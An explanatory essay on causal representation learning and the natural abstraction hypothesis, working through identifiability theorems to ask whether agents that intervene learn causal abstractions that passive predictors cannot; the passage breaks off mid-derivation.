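# Whether agents that intervene can learn causal abstractions that passive learners cannot

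## The question and the ideas it rests on

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to recover hidden quantities, and the causal relations among them, from raw data such as images or text. Several of its theorems show that data from a disturbed system leave fewer candidate explanations than data from the same system left alone. The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. The hypothesis is that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts.

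The theorems seem to count against the hypothesis. A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote, whereas people, animals and robots learn partly by acting and seeing what happens. If acting yields data that settle more causal questions, an agent may be able to learn concepts that a predictor cannot, and the two would then describe the same world differently. Whether that follows depends on several steps that people seldom spell out.

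### Two learners and a barometer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer and a storm. Falling air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings the storm, but the reading doesn't affect the weather.

Consider two learners studying barometer readings and storms. One has only a log of past readings and storms. It is a passive learner, meaning that it neither chooses nor performs any of the actions in its training data. The other can move the barometer's needle. It is an acting learner, meaning that its own actions help produce its data. Both soon find that low readings go with storms. The acting learner can push the needle down on randomly chosen afternoons, see that storms come no more often than usual, and reject the idea that readings cause storms. If nobody touched the needle while the log was being recorded, the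 passive learner's log fits that idea as well as it fits the true explanation.

Air pressure is a *latent variable* here because it helps generate what the log contains but isn't recorded in it. The *mixing map* is the function that turns latent variables into observations, much as a camera turns the positions of the furniture in a room into a grid of pixels. We write this as X = g(V), where V = (V₁, …, Vₙ) are the latent variables, X is what the learner observes, and g is the mixing map. The learner knows neither g nor V. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) assumes that g is smooth and invertible, so the pixels preserve all the information about the furniture's positions. It also assumes that the learner knows the number of latent variables.

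A *structural causal model* gives every variable an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and some independent noise:

Vᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Vᵢ, Uᵢ)

Each equation describes a mechanism. In one, the pressure and the stickiness of the needle determine the barometer's reading; in another, the pressure and other factors affecting the weather determine whether there is a storm. The arrows from cause to effect never form a loop. Such a model summarises correlations and also predicts the effects of interventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* notes.

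An *intervention* changes the mechanism that sets one or more variables and leaves the other mechanisms alone. The simplest kind has its own notation, the do-operator: do(Vᵢ = v) strikes out the equation for Vᵢ and puts the constant v in its place. Holding the needle down by hand is do(reading = low). The storm's equation does not contain the reading, so

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm), although P(storm | reading = low) > P(storm).

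A passive learner can estimate P(storm | reading = low) directly from a long enough log, but it needs more than the log to estimate P(storm | do(reading = low)).

A *perfect* intervention cuts a variable off from its causes. Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, give the example of a drug trial in which a coin flip decides who gets the drug, so age can't affect who takes it. A *soft* intervention only changes how a variable depends on its causes. Their example is paying people an extra 10,000 dollars a year, which raises their income but leaves it dependent on their education and what their parents earned. A causal model's joint distribution is a product with one factor, p(vᵢ | causes of vᵢ), for each variable. A perfect intervention replaces a variable's factor with one that doesn't depend on the variable's causes, and a soft intervention replaces it with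 one that still does.

A *regime* is one condition under which data are collected. For the barometer, ordinary days are one regime and days when somebody holds the needle are another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call regimes "environments". They assume that all environments share one mixing map and one underlying causal model, and differ only because of interventions. They do not assume that the learner is told which variable each intervention targeted.

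An *equivalence class* is the set of models that fit the given data equally well, however much of it there is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will never tell them apart, but a magnet will do it at once. More weighing does not help because telling them apart requires a different kind of data.

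A quantity is *identifiable* when the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions determine it up to a stated set of harmless changes. For example, no weather record could show that Celsius is right and Fahrenheit wrong, but the choice is harmless because each scale converts into the other. Von Kügelgen and colleagues allow two harmless changes. The learner may list the latent variables in a different order, provided the causal graph is relabelled to match, and it may put each variable on a different scale by any smooth, invertible function. It may not blend variables, so a learner whose "pressure" is really pressure plus humidity has not identified the pressure, even if its forecasts are perfect.

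### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, named the natural abstraction hypothesis and gave it its best-known wording. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) proposes that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn" roughly the same high-level concepts and use them to reason about the world. He divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use every day. The third, which he calls convergence, is that many kinds of mind learn approximately the same summaries. His standard example is a gear, which contains an enormous number of atoms, though anyone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only its angle of rotation.

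Different minds are likely to converge on similar abstractions because they have to predict similar things. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review of Wentworth's programme, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movements of the cat's individual hairs don't affect the mouse in any way it could foresee, but the cat's position and direction do. An animal with other aims would still find the position and direction worth tracking. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth also argues from how babies learn words. A baby can learn the word "apple" from an example or two, although the number of ways to sort images into apples and non-apples is astronomically large. The baby must already favour a small set of candidate concepts, and natural abstractions would explain where that set comes from.

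The hypothesis is attractive for alignment because, if it is true, a researcher with the right mathematics should be able to find human concepts in a neural network and use them to check or direct the system. Those concepts matter because people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the quantum states that make them up. Human values, as Wentworth puts it, are a function of humans' latent variables. An AI system with quite different latent variables might contain nothing that corresponds to what people want it to protect.

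The hypothesis is vaguer about whose concepts converge. When asked in the AXRP interview which agents count, Wentworth said the mathematics did not yet address this. *Natural Abstractions* reports his working answer as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which includes brains, neural networks and much else. His 2021 post proposes an experiment on convergence that would train a "predictor/agent", as if either would do. But humans act, while the networks in which researchers hope to find human concepts get most of their training as predictors.

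Two agents can make identical predictions and still explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one such agent's variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's.

### The inference from the theorems

The argument that predictors and agents may part ways has four premises.

1. Interventional data leave a smaller equivalence class than observational data.
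2. Pretrained predictors have only observational data.
3. An agent's actions are interventions in the sense the theorems use.
4. Trained systems represent what their data identify.

Conclusion: agents learn causal abstractions that predictors cannot learn, so the two need not converge.

A causal abstraction, in the conclusion, is a coarser description of a system that still predicts correctly what interventions do.

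Premise 1 comes from the theorems. If A causes B and B causes C, all three are correlated, and A and C become independent once B is known. The same is true if B causes both A and C, so observation cannot separate the two arrangements without further assumptions. Intervening to set A can separate them, because this changes C only if A causes B. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, build their argument around this pair. When the variables are latent, the learner must also account for the mixing map, and the kind of intervention matters. For linear mixing maps, *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) proves that observational data plus one soft intervention on each latent variable may leave a recovered variable mixed with its ancestors (its direct and indirect causes). If the interventions are perfect instead, only the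 variable's scale remains undetermined.

Premise 2 is about pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a fixed body of text or images. Developers usually then train language models further with rewards, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the vast majority of learning happens during passive pretraining. They also note that researchers sometimes cite the inability to learn causal structure from passive observation as a fundamental limit on current machine learning. This worry has a general form in what Joshi and colleagues call Pearl's causal ladder, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The ladder's rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this particular case), and evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims about the next.

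Premise 3 rests on the idea that an agent can do what the experimenter does. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) holds that agents can greatly simplify causal learning by intervening, and that people do this. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) goes further and calls interactivity "the critical component for learning causality".

The argument depends on premise 4, the one people most often leave unstated. Identifiability concerns what an ideal statistician with unlimited data could rule out. A trained network is a single model that a particular training procedure happened to reach. We need a premise connecting the two before we can use a theorem about equivalence classes to draw conclusions about the concepts inside a network.

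Let E_obs be the equivalence class of models left by observation, and E_int the smaller class left by interventions. Data settle a feature of the world when it is the same in every model in the class. Suppose a causal abstraction is the same in every model in E_int but not in every model in E_obs. The agent's data then settle it and the predictor's data do not, so by premise 4 the agent represents it and the predictor does not. The stronger claim in this conclusion is that predictors *cannot* learn some abstraction. It covers every predictor, so one counterexample would refute it. The weaker claim is only that nothing guarantees agents and predictors will converge, so it would still hold if a predictor found the right model by luck.

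### Three contrasts that people run together

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training systems by reward), dismissed next-token prediction as a goal in an interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025): "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." He also objected that language models have no goal, and that they learn from examples of what a person did instead of from the consequences of their own actions. It helps to consider these three objections separately.

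Observational and interventional data differ in whether something changed a mechanism while the data were being collected. It doesn't matter who or what changed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability, an intervention "has no essential connection with human action". For example, a falling branch that jams a barometer's needle can be an intervention, just as a person holding the needle in place can.

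Whether a learner watches or acts is a separate question from whether its data come from an intervention. A student who reads the report of a drug trial only watches, but the trial was an intervention. Lampinen and colleagues similarly ask whether an agent could learn to be a scientist from a textbook of past experiments. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experimenter who looks up the air pressure and freely sets a barometer's dial to match. The experimenter acts, but the dial stays correlated with storms just as if nobody had touched it.

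The difference between predicting and pursuing goals lies in what training rewards, and it is separate from whether the learner acts. A toddler who turns every tap in the house is acting, but may only want to know what the taps do. A program that learns to pick winning moves from records of other people's chess games has a goal, but it only observes during training.

Roy and Parbhoo's paper shows how easily the terms change meaning. They prove a limit on how well language models can tell similar causal graphs apart, assuming that training or prompting keeps a model close to a simple kind of predictor, and they propose an "interventional" agent to get around it. The agent asks a language model with frozen weights whether one variable would change if another were set, and a separate program uses the answers to update the probability it assigns to each candidate graph. The language model supplies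 all the answers about interventions, and no variable in the world is ever set.

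## What observation alone can and cannot settle

A learner that has only observations faces two separate ambiguities. When two quantities are correlated, the observations may fit either direction of causation. When the quantities are latent, the observations may also fit many ways of dividing the hidden state of the world into separate variables. This second ambiguity would remain even if no latent variable affected any other.

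### The direction of causation

The simplest example has two variables, A and B, that follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, use a pair with mean zero in which A has variance 1, B has variance 2 and the covariance between them is 1. Two causal models produce exactly this pair:

- **A → B:** A has variance 1, and B = A + noise, where the noise has variance 1.
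- **B → A:** B has variance 2, and A = B/2 + noise, where the noise has variance 1/2.

In the B → A model, the variance of A is 2/4 + 1/2 = 1, and its covariance with B is 2/2 = 1, as required. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its means, variances and covariances, so everything a passive learner could record has the same distribution under both models. For example, in both models, when B = 5, the values of A are scattered around 2.5 with variance 0.5.

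Now suppose someone sets B to 5. In the A → B model, A does not depend on B, so it stays at N(0, 1), where N(m, v) is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. In the B → A model, A becomes 2.5 plus the usual noise, which is N(2.5, 0.5). Unlike a billion more passive records, a few dozen trials would show which model is right.

This is true of almost all causal models, not just Gaussian ones, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* concerns Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals. In their terms, a higher rung "collapses" to a lower one, for a given true model, if every model that matches the truth on the lower rung also matches it on the higher one. Data from the lower rung would then answer every question on the higher rung. They prove that the rungs almost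 never collapse.

"Almost never" here means that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. The exceptions all concern the step from interventions to counterfactuals. For example, if a fair coin sets X, and Y simply copies X, then observations and experiments together determine every counterfactual about X and Y. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions. For every causal model, some other model fits all the same observations but predicts a different effect for some intervention.

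Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a log in which treatment and recovery are independent, with all four combinations equally common. In the obvious model, one hidden coin determines who gets the treatment and another determines who recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In a rival model that produces the same log, patients get the treatment when the two coins match. They recover if the first coin is heads, or if the second is heads and they were treated. The treatment would therefore help only patients whose first coin is tails and second is heads. These patients never get it in ordinary practice because their coins don't match, so the benefit never appears in the log. Under this model, treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

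"Almost never" in the theorem means that observation leaves at least one causal question open for a typical model, though it may answer many others. The rival models come from the set of all structural causal models over the same variables, including those with hidden common causes. A learner that can rule some of these out in advance may be left with only one. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, since much of their field studies which assumptions make causal inference from observations possible. For a learner that starts with no such assumptions, the theorem does establish the first premise of the argument, that interventions leave fewer candidate models.

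### The choice of coordinates

Suppose a camera watches a lamp whose position z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently, each following N(0, 1). A learner sees only the images. It could explain them with position and brightness, or with two blends:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These blends are the old coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and rotation doesn't change that distance. So the blends are also independent and each follows N(0, 1). A model built on them, with a mixing map that undoes the rotation and then renders the image, produces the same images with the same frequencies.

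The two models make equally good predictions but describe different interventions. Changing z₁ alone moves the lamp, while changing ẑ₁ alone also alters its brightness. Because von Kügelgen and colleagues' standard rules out blends, a learner that settles on ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ has identified neither latent variable.

Statisticians have long known this problem as *factor rotation*. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the standard remedy, *independent component analysis* (ICA), which looks for latent variables that are independent and not Gaussian. This solves the problem when the mixing map is linear. For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so their joint distribution fills a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. At a tip of the diamond, where one coordinate is at its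 largest, the other must be zero, so the rotated coordinates are not independent and the learner can reject them.

The remedy fails when the mixing map can be any smooth, invertible function. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the reason to a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952 and that Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised in 1999. Given any two variables x₁ and x₂, define

z = P(x₂ < its observed value, given x₁)

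If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ their weight, then z is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. A tall person is as likely as a short one to be at the 30th percentile, so z is independent of height. Height and z together also determine weight, so no information is lost. But the construction works from any starting point, such as body mass index combined with the height percentile among people with the same index. This second pair is also independent and explains the data equally well, so independence gives no reason to prefer either pair. Any observed variable could therefore count as an independent component, a result that Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) call "absurd" in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*. Requiring the variables to be non-Gaussian doesn't help, because a further rescaling can give each one any distribution.

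Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, put this in the terms of modern machine learning. A representation is *disentangled* if changing one true latent variable changes only one of its coordinates. They prove that, for any two or more independent latent variables with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. The proof builds f in three steps:

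1. Replace each latent variable by its percentile, and then by the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian.
2. Rotate the result, using a rotation that blends all the coordinates.
3. Reverse the first step, so that each coordinate gets back its original distribution.

For the uniform square, these steps move points around inside the square but leave its outline unchanged, so the diamond test does not detect the nonlinear map. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z must be entangled with respect to f(z), and an observer cannot tell from the images whether z or f(z) generated them.

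*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same group, stresses that more data would not help, because the result holds even with infinitely many samples. It also notes that the theorem covers arbitrary data sets, whereas real data may have structure that leads training towards the true variables. Locatello and colleagues had looked for this in practice by training more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven sets of simple images. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and nobody could have picked out the good networks without labels for the true factors. These networks were small by current standards, but the results show that passive learners with the same data can arrive at different representations.

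### Added assumptions that reveal direction

Assumptions can remove both ambiguities, and the remedy for direction turns out to be the remedy for rotation. Return to the pair A and B, and look at the noise terms in each model. In the A → B model the independent sources of variation are A itself and B − A, which both have variance 1. Call them e₁ and e₂. In the B → A model the independent sources are B and A − B/2. Rescaled to variance 1, these are

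(e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2.

The two causal models differ by a 45-degree rotation of their noise, the same rotation that mixed position with brightness. Observational data cannot reveal the causal direction because the noise is Gaussian and this rotation leaves its distribution unchanged.

If the noise is not Gaussian, observational data can reveal the causal direction. Let B = A + noise, where A and the noise are independent and both uniform between −1 and 1. The reverse model has to express A as B/2 plus some leftover. When B = 2, both A and the noise must equal 1, so the leftover is exactly zero. When B = 0, the leftover can be anything from −1 to 1. The leftover therefore depends on B, so it cannot be independent noise, and only the A → B model fits.

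Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, turn this into a general method, LiNGAM. They show how to discover the complete causal structure from passive data under three assumptions: every effect is linear, no unobserved variable affects two of the observed ones, and the noise terms are not Gaussian. The method first uses linear ICA to find the independent noise terms. For the pair above, it finds that one noise term is A and the other is B − A:

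| | coefficient of A | coefficient of B |
|---|---|---|
| noise term 1 | 1 | 0 |
| noise term 2 | −1 | 1 |

ICA returns these rows in no particular order, so the learner still has to match each noise term to its variable. Every variable must appear in the equation for its own noise, so the diagonal of the table can't contain a zero. Only one ordering of the rows satisfies this. In that ordering, the equation for A's noise does not include B, so A is the cause. With more variables, the assumption that causes never form a loop ensures that only one ordering works.

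LiNGAM shows that a passive learner can sometimes discover the direction of causation. This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because Shimizu and colleagues exclude the theorem's rival models from the start. What observation can settle therefore depends on both the data and the models the learner is willing to consider.

### Added assumptions that recover latent variables

Darmois's construction treats each observation as an independent draw. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that it does not apply to time series, because the true latent variables may change over time in ways that incorrect mixtures of them do not. A passive learner can exploit this by watching a video.

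Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove how much such a learner can recover. LeJEPA is a way of training a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, a network that learns by giving similar internal representations to related views of the same thing, such as two nearby frames of a video. In the world they study, the latent variables z are independent standard Gaussians, and the second view comes from the first by

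z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much carries over from one view to the next. The network sees only g(z) and g(z′), where g is the unknown mixing map. Write h(z) for the representation it gives to the view generated by z. Training solves

minimise E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², subject to h(z) ~ N(0, I).

The first part pulls the two representations together. The constraint requires the representations, across all the data, to look like independent standard Gaussians. Without it, the network could give every image the same representation and get a perfect score.

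Matching distributions would not be enough by itself, since Locatello and colleagues' functions f do that too. The pairs rule these functions out, and the proof shows how. Each coordinate of h has variance 1, so making it differ little between views is the same as making it highly correlated between views. Klindt and colleagues therefore ask which functions of z have the highest correlation. They write each coordinate of h as a sum of *Hermite polynomials*, a family that begins

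z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, …

Under a Gaussian distribution these are uncorrelated with one another, and together they can represent any function with finite variance and mean zero. The step from z to z′ shrinks each of them by a fixed amount. For the quadratic one, the expected value of z′² given z is ρ²z² + 1 − ρ², so the expected value of z′² − 1 is ρ²(z² − 1). In general the polynomial of degree k shrinks by ρᵏ. Products of different latent variables behave in the same way, so z₁z₂ counts as degree 2. If a coordinate of h has a share w₁ of its variance in degree 1, w₂ in degree 2 and so on, its correlation between views is

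w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ.

The shares add up to 1, and ρ is larger than any of its higher powers, so the two sides are equal only if all the variance is in degree 1. With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9, while one with half its variance in degree 2 has a correlation of 0.855. Any nonlinear scrambling therefore lowers the correlation, and the best h is linear. The constraint requires its coordinates to be uncorrelated with variance 1, so h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

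In simulations with up to 2,048 latent variables, a linear readout of the learned representation accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of their variance. The guarantee also weakens gradually, because a bound limits how far h can be from a rotation when training nearly reaches the optimum.

A second theorem shows that, among worlds with independent latent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, linear recovery is guaranteed only if the latent variables are Gaussian. For any distribution, the most predictable function of a latent variable always rises or always falls. That function is linear only if the slope of the log-density is also linear, which makes the log-density quadratic and the distribution Gaussian. With other distributions, the network tends to recover a nonlinear version of each variable, which is a harmless change of scale by von Kügelgen and colleagues' standard.

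*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for language models, which learn to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. In the paper's model of text, a hidden combination of concepts c, such as topic, language and sentiment, generates both the context x and the next token y. Each concept takes finitely many values, the concepts may cause one another in any pattern without loops, and different combinations may produce the same text.

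A language model turns its representation f(x) of the context into probabilities by comparing it with a fixed vector u(y) for each token, so that p(y | x) is proportional to exp(f(x) · u(y)). If training succeeds completely, these probabilities equal the true ones, which are averages over the hidden concepts: p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x). Liu and colleagues set the two expressions equal, take logarithms and solve for the representation. They get

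f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

where the bracket is a list with one entry for each possible combination of concepts, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Thus the representation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to the concepts behind the text. The result needs the token vectors to be varied enough, and it needs the context and next token together to come close to revealing the concepts. It also needs swapping one token for another to change the probabilities of the concepts only a little.

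This explains why researchers can often use a linear formula to read a concept such as sentiment or language from a model's internal activity. It also shows that a system trained only to predict the next token can learn to represent the factors behind its data.

### What the theorems on passive data leave open

LiNGAM requires direct measurements of the variables and no hidden common causes. The barometer and the storm violate the second requirement if the log omits air pressure, their common cause. Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen (2006), in *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models*, treat hidden common causes separately because the full result covers only the case without them. A network that receives pixels or text also has to find the variables before it can infer which causes which.

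The theorem on paired views determines the representation only up to a rotation, which is the ambiguity between lamp position and brightness. This is sometimes harmless. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner chooses the same actions in the rotated coordinates if its costs don't change under rotation, as when the cost is the distance to a goal. A linear fit to a few labelled examples of brightness could also find its direction in the representation. But the unlabelled pairs alone don't identify that direction, and a causal abstraction needs it to predict what happens when brightness changes and position does not.

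The assumptions about the world are also strong. The latent variables must change at similar speeds. If one changes more than twice as fast as another, the network may keep a quadratic function of the slow variable and drop the fast one. Klindt and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment, and recovery was also poor when their data came from a simulated robot arm pursuing goals. Gaussian latent variables aren't enough either, because the proof doesn't cover every rule for getting from z to z′ that preserves their distribution.

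Liu and colleagues' theorem also leaves the choice of coordinates open, but in a different way. Suppose two yes-or-no concepts, "the text is French" and "the text is positive", give four combinations. The same four combinations can be described with "the text is French" and "the answers to the two original questions match". The list of log-probabilities then contains the same four numbers in another order, so the theorem holds for this odd pair of concepts as well as for the natural one. Twenty yes-or-no concepts would also give the list over a million entries, more than a representation made of a few thousand numbers can preserve.

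None of these three theorems guarantees that a passive learner can discover both the latent variables and the causal arrows between them. Shimizu and colleagues recover arrows, but only between measured variables. In Klindt and colleagues' setting, the latent variables are independent, so there are no arrows to find. Liu and colleagues allow concepts to cause one another, but their formula is the same whichever way the arrows point.

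## How interventions narrow the possible latent models

In the Gaussian pair from the last section, A has variance 1 and B = A + N, where the noise N is independent of A and also has variance 1. Now suppose the learner cannot measure A or B. It records only two mixtures of them,

x₁ = 2A + B and x₂ = A + B,

and it does not know the coefficients.

Non-Gaussian noise would no longer reveal the direction of causation. LiNGAM's first step could still find the noise terms A and N, but the learner has no measurements of A and B to compare them with. The noise terms also make a complete model by themselves. Since B = A + N,

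x₁ = 3A + N and x₂ = 2A + N,

so two independent latent variables with no arrow between them produce exactly the same data. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) show in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* that every linear model of this kind has such a rival. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the nonlinear version, which they call the "spurious ICA solution". A passive learner in this position cannot tell whether the world contains any causal relations among its latent variables at all.

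### What an intervention changes

The inverse of the covariance matrix shows the effect of an intervention most clearly. The density of the Gaussian pair is proportional to exp(−Q/2), where Q is the sum of the squared noise terms, each divided by its variance:

Q = A² + (B − A)² = 2A² − 2AB + B².

The inverse covariance matrix, with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), holds the coefficients of Q. The square A² comes from the mechanism that sets A, and (B − A)² comes from the mechanism that sets B, so an intervention on one variable changes only one square. The covariance matrix is less convenient because a change in the variance of A alters every entry.

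Suppose an intervention reduces the variance of A from 1 to 1/4. Then A² becomes 4A², and the matrix changes by (3, 0; 0, 0). This change has rank one because it comes from a single square, 3A². In a separate regime, a perfect intervention on B gives it fresh random values with variance 1, independent of A. B² then replaces (B − A)², and the change, B² − (B − A)², has rank two because it involves two different squares.

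The learner sees none of this directly, since it has only x₁ and x₂. But A = x₁ − x₂ and B = 2x₂ − x₁, so each square of latent variables is also a square of observed ones:

| Regime | Q in terms of the observations | Inverse covariance matrix | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | (x₁ − x₂)² + (3x₂ − 2x₁)² | (5, −7; −7, 10) | |
| Variance of A cut to 1/4 | 4(x₁ − x₂)² + (3x₂ − 2x₁)² | (8, −10; −10, 13) | (3, −3; −3, 3), rank one |
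| Perfect intervention on B | (x₁ − x₂)² + (2x₂ − x₁)² | (2, −3; −3, 5) | (−3, 4; 4, −5), rank two |

The learner can estimate the three matrices from its records and subtract them. The first subtraction gives 3(x₁ − x₂)². Only x₁ − x₂ and its multiples produce that square, so the learner has found A, up to scale, without knowing the mixing coefficients.

The ranks are the same as before because the mixing map is linear and invertible. If H is the matrix that turns observations back into latent variables, a change D in the latent variables' inverse covariance becomes HᵀDH in the observations' inverse covariance, and HᵀDH has the same rank as D. Squires and colleagues prove that intervening on a variable with no causes changes the inverse covariance by a matrix of rank one, and intervening on any other variable changes it by a matrix of rank two, apart from a special case discussed below.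 The learner can therefore tell that the target in the third row has a cause, and with only two latent variables the cause must be the other one.

The learner can also recover B. In the third regime A and B are independent, so Q must be a multiple of (x₁ − x₂)² plus one other square. Subtracting that multiple from Q leaves a perfect square only if the multiple is 1. The remainder is then (x₁ − 2x₂)², so B is x₁ − 2x₂ up to sign and scale. The same subtraction in the first regime leaves (2x₁ − 3x₂)², which gives the noise N. The learner can then see that B is made from N and A, which completes the model.

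### How many interventions it takes

Either intervention alone would have left more than one model that fits the data. If only A's variance changes, the model with independent latent variables A and N fits both regimes. So does a model with latent variables A and B + cA, for any number c. The learner has identified A but can't tell whether A affects the other latent variable.

The perfect intervention on B reveals more, since its rank-two change shows that there is an arrow. Squires and colleagues note that the remaining numbers still appear not to be identifiable, on the basis of preliminary computations. The example shows how this can happen. Consider the blends

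C = A − 2B and D = 2A + B.

In ordinary data, C has variance 5, and D equals −C plus independent noise of variance 5. When somebody intervenes on B, C still has variance 5, but D becomes independent of C. Both regimes therefore exactly fit a model in which C causes D and the intervention is a perfect one on D. The learner knows that one latent variable causes another, but can't tell which of two incompatible accounts of those variables is correct.

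Squires and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with any number d of latent variables, observational data plus one perfect intervention on each variable identify the whole model, up to the order and scale of the variables. They also prove that the worst case requires at least d single-variable interventions. When the variables can be measured directly, the worst case requires only d − 1, so not knowing the mixing map adds one intervention.

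The proof is also a procedure:

1. Find the regimes in which the inverse covariance changes by a matrix of rank one. These are interventions on variables with no causes.
2. Remove the directions already found from the other regimes' changes, and look again for changes of rank one. These now belong to variables whose causes are all among those already found.
3. Repeat until every regime has a place in the causal order.
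4. Use the independence that perfect interventions create to separate each variable from its causes, as with B above.

The learner doesn't need to know in advance which variable each intervention targeted, or even which regime had no intervention. Squires and colleagues simulated 500 random models with five latent and ten observed variables, and the errors shrank as they raised the sample size from 2,500 to 250,000. They also built simulations from measurements of 90,000 lung cancer cells with different mutations. The causal effects were weaker in these simulations, and the researchers used between one million and 100 million samples.

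The requirement of d interventions applies when each regime changes one variable. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that if each regime may change several variables at once, the number of regimes need only grow with the logarithm of the number of latent variables. They also give guarantees for finite samples.

### Why soft interventions leave more open

Suppose an intervention only weakens the effect of A on B, so that B = wA + N with w falling from 1 to 1/2. Take any number c and define B̂ = B + cA. Then

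B̂ = (w + c)A + N,

which is a model of the same form with a different weight. It fits both regimes, whatever the value of c. A perfect intervention removes this freedom. It sets w to zero, so B becomes independent of A, whereas B̂ still depends on A with weight c. Only c = 0 survives.

Some soft interventions reveal even less. If an intervention changes only the variance of N, w stays at 1 in every regime. Setting c = −1 then gives the model with no arrow, which fits all the data. The change in the inverse covariance also has rank one, as it would if B had no cause. Squires and colleagues exclude such interventions by assumption and give an example with two latent variables in which one such intervention on each variable leaves the arrow undetermined.

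With more variables, blending can also affect the graph. Suppose A affects B, B affects C, and A also affects C directly. Squires and colleagues show that soft interventions on all three variables can fail to rule out a rival model that has no direct arrow from A to C. The learner can identify each variable's ancestors, but not which of them are direct causes.

These examples all have linear mechanisms. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* allows nonlinear mechanisms but keeps the mixing map linear, and finds that nonlinearity helps. Its method compares *score functions*, the gradients of the log-density, which for Gaussian data contain the same information as the inverse covariance matrix. In a linear Gaussian model, changing one mechanism alters the score in at most two independent directions, however many causes the variable has. In a sufficiently nonlinear model, each cause adds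 another direction, so soft interventions reveal every direct arrow. A recovered variable can then mix only with the variables that *surround* it, meaning those that directly cause both it and everything it directly affects. In the chain A → B → C, the learner recovers B unmixed, because A has no direct effect on C. But C has no effects, so its only direct cause, B, surrounds it, and the learner may recover a mixture of B and C instead of C alone.

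### Curved mixing maps and the range of possible values

Camera images are not linear mixtures of object positions. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) allows the mixing map to be a polynomial and makes no assumption about how the latent variables depend on one another. It uses the *support*, the set of values the latent variables can take, instead of covariances.

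Observation alone already goes some way here. Suppose one latent variable z produces several observations through polynomials of degree two, and the learner's estimate ẑ must also reproduce them through polynomials of degree two. The observations then determine both ẑ and ẑ² as polynomials in z of degree two at most. If ẑ itself had degree two, ẑ² would have degree four, which is impossible. So ẑ is a linear function of z plus a constant. The general version of this argument gives

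ẑ = Mz + c,

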